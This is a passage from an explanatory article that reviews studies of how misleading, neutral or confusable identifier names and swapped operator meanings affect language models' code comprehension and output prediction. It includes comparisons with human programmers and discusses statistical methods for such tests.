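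The method makes the exact figures hard to interpret. Each model wrote its own description of the original code, but for the obfuscated code, according to the methods section, each model rewrote the program to make it readable and GPT-4o then described the result. A weaker model could lose points by rewriting the code badly or gain them from GPT-4o's help. Other language models judged the descriptions, and a different pair of judges was used for the original code than for the obfuscated code.

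Nikiema and colleagues also ran the rewritten programs, and report that up to 90% of the best models' rewrites of renamed code passed the tests. This is weak evidence of understanding, because a renamed program already works and a model could pass by copying it. The same test is more informative for encrypted code if it also checks that the model has removed the encryption.

### Familiar names with new meanings

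An older experiment set a false name against an explicit statement of what the name meant. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used Python's built-in functions, such as `len`, which gives the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. Python allows a program to exchange them:

```python
len, print = print, len

def show_size(word):
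    len(print(word))
```

After the first line, `print` returns the length of its input and `len` displays its input. Given "cat", the function displays 3. The usual `print(len(word))` would now display "cat" and then crash, because `len` would return `None`, which has no length.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from public projects and swapped two built-in names at the top of each. They prepared two versions of each function's body, a correct one that accounted for the swap and an incorrect one that ignored it, then calculated which version each model assigned a higher probability. Every model assigned a higher probability to the incorrect version for every function.

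In several model families, larger models preferred the wrong answer more strongly. This is *inverse scaling*, in which performance gets worse as models grow. It was clearest in Meta's OPT and OpenAI's text-based GPT-3 models. The trend was flatter in models trained specifically on code. The larger of two Codex models seemed to do better, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Probability is a harsh measure here because code like `len(print(word))` is very rare in real programs, so a model trained to predict text should assign it a low probability. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 less than 4%, while guessing would give 50%. Scores this far below chance mean that the names' familiar meanings steered the models to the wrong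 answer, which Face/Off's two-choice results couldn't establish.

The same problem occurs outside code. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. The researchers attributed this to larger models relying more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

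However, McKenzie and colleagues note that on several of the contest's tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again in even larger ones. Longer reasoning does not seem to bring the problem back either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that reasoning models got little or no worse on tasks from the contest when they reasoned for longer.

The closest later test on code swapped operators instead of built-in names. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each symbol meant. The models had to work out the final value of every variable. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `7 + 2` meant 5. In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient alphabet replaced the operators and keywords.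 These conditions roughly correspond to misleading and neutral names, respectively.

The table gives accuracy on 162 short programs adapted by people, with the rules written in two different notations.

| Model | First notation: usual / exchanged / unfamiliar | Second notation: usual / exchanged / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to reason in steps | 78% / 2% / 38% | 65% / 3% / 27% |
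| QwQ 32B | 98% / 71% / 82% | 98% / 7% / 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% / 41% / 84% | 100% / 63% / 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% / 79% / 94% | 100% / 79% / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 97% / 94% | 99% / 98% / 100% |

GPT-4o-mini almost always failed when familiar symbols had new meanings, even when it wrote out its steps. The other four models are reasoning models, and they generally did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was barely affected, but GPT-5-mini still lost about 20 points. With exchanged operators, QwQ scored 7% when the rules were written one way and 71% when they were written another. Testing only one version could have suggested either that QwQ couldn't override a familiar meaning or that it usually could.

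The problem returned in longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of nearly 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% when operators had their usual meanings. When the operators were exchanged, it scored 26% or 39%, depending on the notation. Unfamiliar symbols also lowered the score, but by less. It is easy to treat `+` as subtraction once, but a long program gives the model many chances to make a mistake.

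Thimmaiah and colleagues exchanged the meanings of operators without editing the program's text, so the correct answer could change. A renaming test edits the text but doesn't affect what the program does. Both tests put familiar words or symbols in conflict with the program's behavior, but the operator test also required a model to learn new rules from the prompt. Predicting what ordinary Python does with a variable called `largest` doesn't require learning new rules.

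Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task in a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, to test whether the models had failed only because working out every value takes so many steps. They asked openly available models only whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke. The models still did especially poorly when the rules swapped operators or introduced unfamiliar symbols, and they were less accurate on longer and more complex programs.

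Each invalid program contained one of five mistakes, such as using a variable before declaring it or placing `break` outside a loop. When familiar operators were given new meanings, a model could ignore the new rules and still spot most of the mistakes, because only division by zero directly involved a changed operator. With unfamiliar symbols, it had to consult the rules just to recognise a `break`.

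## Testing output prediction when names change

Output prediction is the strictest renaming test because the code and input determine the answer, and a model is usually unlikely to guess it. Published estimates of how much renaming lowers performance still differ, even for the same model, and much of the variation seems to come from differences in prompts, settings and scoring rules.

### Comparing results program by program

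Because every program appears in every naming condition, the experimenter can compare each program with itself. Take a model that gets 90 of 100 programs right with original names and 78 with misleading ones. Its results might break down like this:

| | Right with misleading names | Wrong with misleading names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with original names | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Wrong with original names | 3 | 7 | 10 |
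| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Only the 18 programs whose result changed reveal anything about the effect of the names. If renaming made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *McNemar's test* checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With *b* programs that went from right to wrong and *c* that went from wrong to right, it calculates

*χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 3)² / 18 = 8*

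which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.005. When few results change, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin split 15 to 3 or more unevenly about 0.8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same 12-point drop would be less convincing if 22 programs had gone from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The exact probability would then be 5%. A 95% confidence interval for the drop is approximately

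*(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n*

where *n* is the number of programs. It runs from 4 to 20 points in the first case and from 1 to 23 in the second. A paper that gives only the two accuracies leaves readers unable to tell these cases apart.

McNemar's test requires a single result for each program in each condition. With several runs, the experimenter can average each program's drop and then estimate the uncertainty in the overall drop with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample of programs from those tested and recalculates the overall drop. The experimenter should also average results for several inputs to the same program, since a model that misunderstands a program will often get all of them wrong.

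It also helps to run the original programs twice to see how many results change without renaming. If renaming changes no more results than that, it may have had no effect.

### Four kinds of renaming

Le and colleagues compared summaries with output prediction on programs from ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o also scored the summaries, including its own.

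On ClassEval, removing names lowered the scores for summaries of whole classes by 11 to 29 points. GPT-4o's score fell the most, from 87.3 to 58.7. In one example, it recognised a game of Minesweeper from names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `sweep`. Without those names, it described the code line by line and never mentioned a game. On LiveCodeBench, three models lost only 3 to 6 points, and Llama improved slightly. Names in contest programs are already short, and a familiar algorithm is often recognisable from its structure.

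For output prediction, the researchers kept only programs with many decision points, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and told the models to simulate each one step by step. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over five runs.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Confusable | Other-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
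| Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming lowered accuracy in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Misleading names did surprisingly little harm on LiveCodeBench, lowering accuracy by an average of 3 points. Confusable names were the worst condition there for all four models, with an average drop of 14 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points with misleading names, compared with 14.2 with confusable names.

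If the models had relied on the meanings of names, misleading names should have hurt them most. Confusable names suggest nothing false, so the models' main difficulty seems to have been keeping track of which variable was which. In another example, GPT-4o correctly traced a program with confusable names, which is consistent with occasional slips rather than a general inability to follow such code. Unusual tokens may also have contributed. The other-domain names, which included `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6`, lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.8 points, even though these two are rare but easy to tell apart.

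The results on ClassEval are less clear. GPT-4o did better with confusable names than with neutral or misleading ones, whereas DeepSeek lost more than 20 points with confusable names. The test used only 37 programs, so each accounts for 2.7 points, and most of GPT-4o's differences are one or two programs. Le and colleagues also did not count how often wrong answers matched what the false names suggested, so a few errors may still have come from the models relying on those names.

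### Checking for remembered answers

To check for contamination, Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write new inputs that led to different outputs. They removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a match with the old output could easily be chance.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for a new input 13 times when the code had its original names, 5 times when the names were confusable and 2 times when they were misleading. Llama did so 9, 5 and 3 times. DeepSeek never did so on LiveCodeBench, and did so only twice on ClassEval. These counts are small, but a wrong answer that exactly matches the published answer to a different question is hard to explain without recall.

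Le and colleagues conclude that names help models recall memorised answers, and that losing this help partly explains the drop in accuracy. Their figures count against the second claim. Misleading names reduced GPT-4o's recall more than confusable names did, yet its accuracy barely changed with misleading names and fell by 14 points with confusable ones. GPT-4o could probably work out most of the answers it remembered. Llama shows the same pattern across the two kinds of names. If lost recall were the main cause of the drop, misleading names should have lowered accuracy at least as much as confusable ones. DeepSeek, which showed no sign of recall on LiveCodeBench, still lost 7.5 points there with confusable names.

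### A large drop in one model

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a collection of 800 short Python functions written by a language model. Every function is called `f`, so renaming can't remove an informative function name. Spiess and colleagues replaced the identifiers with names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names more often. The new names were ordinary but usually irrelevant, and they weren't chosen to suggest a particular wrong answer.

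All 14 models did worse after renaming, by an average of 4.3 points, and the drop was significant for six of them by McNemar's test. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, and without it the average drop was 2.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro also started at 99.2% but fell only to 98.4%, which was not a significant drop. GPT-5.2 was wrong on about six programs before renaming, so at most about six could have improved. Around 190 must have gone from right to wrong, which is far too many to be due to chance.

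But other changes also had this effect. In separate tests, the researchers rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and changed the inputs. In another, they reworded the prompt to ask the model to pay attention to types and to the possibility that the code would stop with an error. The table shows accuracy for the three proprietary models. The last two rows cover 684 of the programs, on which the original scores were almost the same as on all 800.

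| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Names | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Structure of the code | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Wording of the prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |

Rewording the prompt while keeping the programs, names and inputs the same lowered GPT-5.2's score about as much as renaming did. The 23-point drop from renaming is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.2 depends on names in particular. Its 99.2% on the unchanged test is the unusual result, since every change lowered the score to between 75% and 80%.

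Spiess and colleagues also calculated how often a model predicted the correct output for all ten of a program's inputs. GPT-5.2 did so for 56% of programs, which they take as a sign of unreliable understanding. But its errors must have been concentrated in certain programs, and it handled many of the others reliably. If the errors had been spread evenly, an accuracy of 79.6% would have given ten correct answers for only about 10% of programs (0.796¹⁰).

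### Recall and reasoning settings

Differences in the models' settings may explain part of this, though Spiess and colleagues did not test this possibility. They used each proprietary model with its default settings. The default reasoning level is "none" for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, and "high" for Gemini 3, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. It appears to be medium for the earlier GPT-5 family, which includes GPT-5 Nano, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5*.

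The experiment therefore probably compared a model that answered immediately with two that reasoned first. The prompt also included an instruction to output only the completed answer, which left GPT-5.2 little room to write out its steps. OpenAI recommends asking GPT-5.2 to outline its steps when reasoning is off. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano was more stable because it might be a compressed version of a larger model, but the difference in default reasoning is a simpler explanation.

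GPT-5.2 may have scored 99.2% on the original test because it recalled the answers, since a lack of reasoning doesn't explain that score. CRUXEval appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* model page lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, so the benchmark and its answers could have been in the training data. If so, GPT-5.2 scores about 76% when it answers immediately, and recall raised its score to 99% only when everything matched the published test. With the reworded prompt, it scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on new ones, which fits this explanation well because familiar inputs no longer gave it an advantage.

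This remains an inference, and its weak point is that recall would have to depend heavily on the prompt's wording, since rewording the prompt left the program and the input unchanged. That is possible, because the researchers' first prompt came from the published benchmark. Alternatively, the requests for the original test may have run under different conditions from the others, for instance with reasoning switched on. Running GPT-5.2 again on both original and renamed programs, with reasoning set explicitly to "none" and then to "high", would help distinguish these explanations.

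Gemini 3's training data could also include CRUXEval, since Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. But its high scores on new inputs show that it could do well without memorized answers.

The prompt mattered even more when an input caused a program to stop with an error. With the published prompt, which doesn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 named the correct error in 15% of cases. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised this to 81%, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 49% to 98%. A tester who used only the published prompt might have concluded that neither model could follow failing code, when the main problem was that the prompt didn't say an error was an acceptable answer.

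The same instruction can lower scores on the original items, where GPT-5.2 dropped 23 points. The model began to predict errors in programs that ran normally, but this happened in only about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, too few to account for the drop.

### Immediate answers and written steps

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of reasoning more clearly. It tested 17 models on 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, applying the same formatting step to the original and the changed code. When the researchers replaced the identifiers with neutral names and asked for immediate answers, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench.

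Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to function names, which are meaningful in LiveCodeBench but not in CRUXEval. That is plausible, but the two collections also differ in other ways, including program length and complexity. The three models with the highest original scores on LiveCodeBench also had the largest drops there: 16.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16.4 for DeepSeek V3 and 18.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They may have been better at using informative names or at recalling well-known contest problems from their titles.

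The LiveCodeBench average is also less precise than an average over 479 independent questions would be. Lam and colleagues report that the questions come from 85 solutions on the contest site LeetCode, so many questions concern the same code. A bootstrap should resample the 85 solutions and keep the questions about each one together.

Replacing names with neutral ones lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points across the two collections, while misleading comments lowered it by 13.5. Unlike a neutral name, which gives no information about what a line of code does, a comment can directly contradict it.

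The main comparison of immediate and step-by-step answers combined neutral names with awkwardly rewritten conditions and useless extra code, so it did not isolate the effect of renaming. The models lost an average of 25% of their original accuracy when they answered immediately and 15% when they wrote out their steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original code rose from 69% to 92% when it wrote out its steps, and its relative loss from the combined changes shrank from 20% to 5%.

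The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost at most 1.8 points on the same combined changes, but they wrote much more before answering. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 906 tokens to 1,618, and o3-mini's, on its high setting, rose from 1,084 to 2,632. In the human experiments, too, worse names often slowed readers more clearly than they reduced accuracy. Experimenters should therefore record how many tokens a model uses, since accuracy can stay the same while the work increases. The models must have used some of the extra tokens here on the useless code, though, so these figures don't show how much work the new names caused.

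More reasoning did not protect every model from false hints about the answer. When the researchers added a comment with a plausible but incorrect hint, o3-mini on its high reasoning setting lost 28 points on LiveCodeBench, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one. A misleading variable name is usually a much weaker clue to the answer than an explicit hint.

### When renaming seems to help

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models on the same two collections and got almost the opposite results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They replaced names with random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`. In their examples, they rename only one variable per program. The table compares their results with those of Spiess and colleagues.

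| Study | Collection | GPT-5.2: original / renamed | Gemini 3: original / renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues | CRUXEval | 99.2% / 75.8% | 99.2% / 98.4% |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | CRUXEval | 86.0% / 87.0% | 76.8% / 66.2% |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | LiveCodeBench | 97.1% / 98.5% | 100.0% / 68.1% |

The seven smaller models also did better after renaming on both collections. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, and SemCoder from 48.0% to 62.4%. Random strings are unlikely to make code that much easier to follow.

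The scoring is a more likely explanation for SemCoder's improvement. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two renamed versions of each program and reported the share of distinct programs for which a model gave a correct prediction. If one correct answer was enough for a program to count, a model had up to two chances with renamed code but only one with the original. A model with an independent 48% chance of success on each version would get at least one of two right 73% of the time, so the extra chance could easily account for the improvement.

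Most of the models also had up to five attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, the researchers told the model it was wrong and asked it to try again. This procedure measures whether a model can eventually find the answer with help, and it can hide cases where a name misled the model at first. Researchers running a renaming test should score the first answer separately.

An extra chance can't explain why Gemini 3 did worse with new names. Its score on the original CRUXEval programs is also puzzling. It scored 76.8% with up to five attempts, while Spiess and colleagues recorded 99.2% with one. The researchers who allowed five attempts also limited each exchange to five minutes and asked for explanations of no more than 1,000 tokens, which could have affected a model that reasons at length by default. But the same limits applied to the original LiveCodeBench programs, on which Gemini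 scored 100%. The drop with new names is too inconsistent with the rest of the evidence to establish that Gemini 3 depends on names.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also changed the structure of the programs and report much larger drops, of up to 70 points. The largest came from unrolling loops, which moved the last one or two repetitions outside the loop. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 then scored nearly the same, 29.0% and 29.6%. If programs without a suitable loop counted as failures, no model could have scored much higher. These drops are therefore a doubtful standard for judging how large the effect of renaming is.

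In a separate part of the study, experts read every explanation that accompanied a correct answer on the original LiveCodeBench programs. They found flawed reasoning behind 55% of Llama 3.2's correct answers and 10% of Qwen2.5-Coder's, but only 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Weak models evidently reach many right answers by luck or habit. Reading the explanations for renamed programs could show where a name led a model to an error, for instance if it wrongly wrote that `largest` holds the biggest number so far.

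### Newer models

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of how renaming identifiers affects output prediction in any model released since July. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the most demanding work. It is therefore unknown how much renaming lowers the accuracy of the strongest current models.

Some recent work comes close to this test. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's predictions stay the same across different programs that do the same thing, and whether the model can work out values partway through a run. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) offers 14 ways to alter whole projects without changing their behaviour, for testing models that use tools to work on software. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave models the programs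 from the student experiment on obfuscation.

Testing newer models requires harder programs than CRUXEval's, because a model that scores 99% in every condition leaves little room to detect a difference. One way to make programs harder is to make their runs longer. Spiess and colleagues found that accuracy across all 14 models fell from 59% when a run involved at most one decision, such as an `if` or another pass through a loop, to 34% when it involved more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that did not follow this trend, so testing the best models may require even longer runs.

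### What to check when accuracy drops

A renaming drop on a public benchmark could come from recall, so the first step is to repeat both naming conditions with new inputs. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Published inputs | New inputs | 
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 95% | 80% |
| Misleading names | 78% | 77% |

Replacing the original names with misleading ones lowers accuracy by 17 points on the published inputs but only 3 on the new ones. The new inputs are hardly any harder, since accuracy with misleading names is almost the same on both. Most of the 17-point drop therefore seems to be lost recall of specific answers. Recall would be a poor explanation if accuracy with the original names had stayed at 94% on the new inputs. Neither Le and colleagues nor Spiess and colleagues report accuracy for all four combinations of original or misleading names with published or new inputs.

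Changing the logic can serve the same purpose. *SCRBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if an edit changes what a program does, includes this function:

```python
def hexagonal_num(n):
    return n * (2 * n - 1)
```

A function whose second line is `return n * (2 * n - 1)` returns 28 for an input of 4. One of the edits swaps multiplication with division and addition with subtraction, so the line becomes `return n / (2 / n + 1)` and the function returns about 2.67. A model that still answers 28 has relied on the function's name or on its memory of the formula. To tell which, the experimenter must also give the edited function a neutral name.

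The experimenter should next write at least one prompt that doesn't come from the benchmark, and use each prompt with both the original and renamed programs. If accuracy falls by 20 points with a new prompt and the original names, as it did for GPT-5.2, a similar drop after renaming is weak evidence that the names matter. If renaming lowers accuracy by about the same amount with every prompt, the prompt's wording is probably not the cause.

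The experimenter should also set the amount of reasoning explicitly, because defaults vary between models and can change between versions. If renaming lowers accuracy but the drop disappears when the model reasons for longer, this shows that names influenced its quick answers but did not stop it from tracing the code. The experimenter should count answers that exceed a time or token limit separately from wrong predictions, since renamed programs may take longer to work through.

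Finally, the experimenter can use programs written after the model's training data ends, which for GPT-5.2 means after August 2025. New programs may be harder or easier than those in the benchmark, so the experimenter compares how much renaming lowers accuracy on each set, rather than accuracy itself. Even a recent program may contain a familiar algorithm, which a model can recognise without having seen the exact code. Renamed benchmarks also lose their value once they are public, because future models may train on them. Le and colleagues, for example, have released their renamed ClassEval programs. Generating new names for each test avoids that problem, although a model may still have memorised the underlying program.

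## Comparing models with people on the same programs

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested seven language models on the same 20 functions, in the same five versions, that students had worked through in a study by Nguyen and colleagues. This is the closest comparison so far between models and people on renamed code. They conclude that the same functions are hard for reasoning models and for people, and that no model handles misleading names as experienced programmers do. The first conclusion has some support, but we learn little about names from it, and the second is based on very few answers.

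### Seven small models and 50 students

The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the newest dated from July 2025. Each model answered every version of every function 25 times, so every percentage below for a model comes from 500 answers, about four times as many as the students gave per version.

| | Original names | Neutral | Misleading | Flattened | Flattened, neutral |
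|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| **Other models** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
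| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| **Students** | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 31.1% |

Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill and SmolLM3 scored high enough for a drop to mean much. Neutral names barely changed either model's score, but misleading names lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill's by 12 points and SmolLM3's by about 11. Misleading names lowered Qwen3's score by only 0.2 points, but it started at 5.2, so the small drop is not evidence that such names don't affect it.

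Llama did better overall with neutral names than with original ones, but its accuracy rose from 10% to 30% in JavaScript and fell from 21% to 16% in Python. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that small changes to names can discourage superficial pattern matching and encourage deeper reasoning. That explanation would have to account for the improvement appearing in only one language. Each language had only ten functions, so a few unusual ones could produce the whole pattern.

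The averages also combine 21 different prompts. Some asked the model to simulate the code line by line, and others added irrelevant code, gave it something to remember, or cut it off after 50 tokens. On the 20 functions with their original names, Phi-4-mini got none right with a plain request, but 13 with a worked example and an instruction to go line by line. Its average of 6% therefore reflects the prompts more than its ability to follow code.

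SmolLM3 was right 49.6% of the time when it gave a final answer but only 38.8% of the time overall, so about a fifth of its attempts had no final answer and were counted as wrong. If it reached its length limit more often when names were longer, part of its drop in accuracy would come from the length of the names rather than their meaning.

### Subtracting the human drop from the model's

DeepSeek-R1-Distill lost 12.0 points to misleading names and the students lost 2.4, so the model seems to depend on names much more than people do. To test this, an experimenter should subtract one drop from the other and calculate the uncertainty of the result:

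*D = (M_original − M_misleading) − (H_original − H_misleading)*

*SE(D) = √[SE(model's drop)² + SE(human drop)²]*

The model's accuracy (*M*) drops by 12.0 points and human accuracy (*H*) by 2.4, a difference of 9.6 points. The standard error is 6.2 points for the human drop and 3.1 for the model's, if the model's 500 answers to each version are independent. Together they give the difference a standard error of 6.9 points and a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 23, so the model may lose far more accuracy than people or slightly less.

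The model's drop is statistically significant and the students' is not, but this does not show that the model loses more. The model's interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a loss of 18, and the students' from a gain of 10 to a loss of 15. Any loss between about 6 and 15 points is therefore plausible for both.

The two languages tell different stories:

| | Model's drop | Students' drop | Difference |
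|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 19.6 | 17.1 | 2.5 |
| Python | 4.4 | −12.5 | 16.9 |

In JavaScript, misleading names reduced the model's and the students' performance by about the same amount. Almost all of the overall difference comes from Python, where the students did better with misleading names than with the original ones. That improvement could easily be due to chance, and if it is, so is most of the evidence that the model is more easily misled than the students.

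It is also unclear whether the model and the students differ in which kind of change harmed them most. Misleading names hurt DeepSeek-R1-Distill more than flattening did, while flattening hurt the students more. But the difference between the two gaps is 9 points, with an interval from −4 to 23, which includes zero.

More runs of the model would not fix this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the students. If a model's true loss is 10 points larger than people's, a study needs a standard error of about 3.6 points to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the model added almost no uncertainty, that would take about 380 human answers per version, roughly three times as many as Nguyen and colleagues collected.

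These calculations also treat the answers as independent, although 25 of the model's answers in each version concern the same function. It is better to calculate the model's drop minus the human drop for each function and average the results. A bootstrap should then resample whole functions, because a function with a particularly deceptive name may mislead both people and the model.

The two groups also started from different levels of accuracy. Losing 12 points from 64% is not obviously the same as losing 12 from 40%, and a reader at 5% can't lose 12. One remedy is to compare odds instead of percentages. Misleading names divided the model's odds of a correct answer by 1.64 and the students' by 1.11. The ratio of these two figures is 1.5, but its interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.6, which includes 1 (no difference). Where odds and percentages disagree, an experimenter should choose programs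 on which people and models start from about the same accuracy.

### Whether models and people find the same functions hard

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen compared accuracy item by item, because two readers can lose the same amount of accuracy on average while struggling with different programs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

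| Model | Type | Correlation with students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reasoning | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Code | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Code | 0.02 |

Only the four correlations for reasoning models were statistically significant. Each correlation seems to cover the 100 combinations of a function and a version, since the reported *p*-values fit a sample of about that size.

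These figures understate the resemblance in one respect, because the human accuracy for each combination comes from only about six answers. If the students' overall accuracy of 36.5% is typical, each of these accuracies has a standard error of √(0.365 × 0.635 / 6), or about 20 percentage points. A function that half of all students could solve might easily get two or four correct answers out of six instead of three. Even if the combinations had exactly the same order of difficulty for a model as for people, the model's results would not match such noisy human accuracies perfectly.

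Courrieu, Brand-D'Abrescia and colleagues (2010), in *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models*, worked out how much noise of this kind limits a correlation. They were studying how quickly people read words, but the reasoning carries over. Let *q* be the variance in true difficulty between items divided by the variance of a single person's result around it. If *n* people respond to each item, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of that size is

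*R = nq / (nq + 1)*

and the highest correlation that a perfect predictor can expect with one group's averages is √*R*.

The true variation between the 100 combinations is unknown. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, *q* would be about 0.04 / 0.19 = 0.21. With six answers per combination, *R* would be 0.56 and the limit about 0.75, so a correlation of 0.47 would be nearly two-thirds of that limit. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide to rank correlations. If the model's own scores are noisy, the limit is lower.

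Noise is not a good reason to dismiss the correlations, then. The greater difficulty is what they measure. Some functions are hard with any names, and both people and models will tend to do badly on all five versions of them. This alone can produce a high correlation, even if renaming affects people and models in opposite ways. Here are invented results for four functions, as percentages:

| Function | People: original | Misleading | Drop | Model: original | Misleading | Drop |
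|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 5 | 95 | 75 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 10 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The ordinary correlation between people and the model is 0.97 across the eight pairs of accuracies but −1 across the four pairs of drops in accuracy. It is negative for the drops because the more a name misleads people, the less it misleads the model. To test whether the same names mislead both, an experimenter has to correlate the drops.

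The programming language can also inflate a correlation between people's and models' raw accuracy. The students did much better in Python than in JavaScript, and so did DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which averaged 68% in Python and 49% in JavaScript. Most Python items therefore rank above most JavaScript items for both the students and the model. This may be because of which ten functions the researchers drew for each language.

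If differences between functions account for most of the correlation, the 100 items provide little more information than 20 functions would. With 20 independent items, a correlation of 0.37 would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.7 and would not be significant. The contrast between types of model is also uncertain, because Qwen3's correlation of 0.30 and DeepSeek-Coder's 0.10 could differ by chance even with 100 independent items.

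Phi-4-mini, one of the models that scored about 5%, had the highest correlation with the students but got only about 106 of its 2,500 answers right, an average of one for each combination. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that weak reasoning models share people's sources of difficulty even when they fail. A simpler explanation is that the students and the models both sometimes guessed. At least one of the functions returns only true or false, so a guess has an even chance of being right, whereas a guess is very unlikely to match an answer such as 927. Repeating the analysis without functions that have only a few possible outputs would show how much of the correlation depends on guessing.

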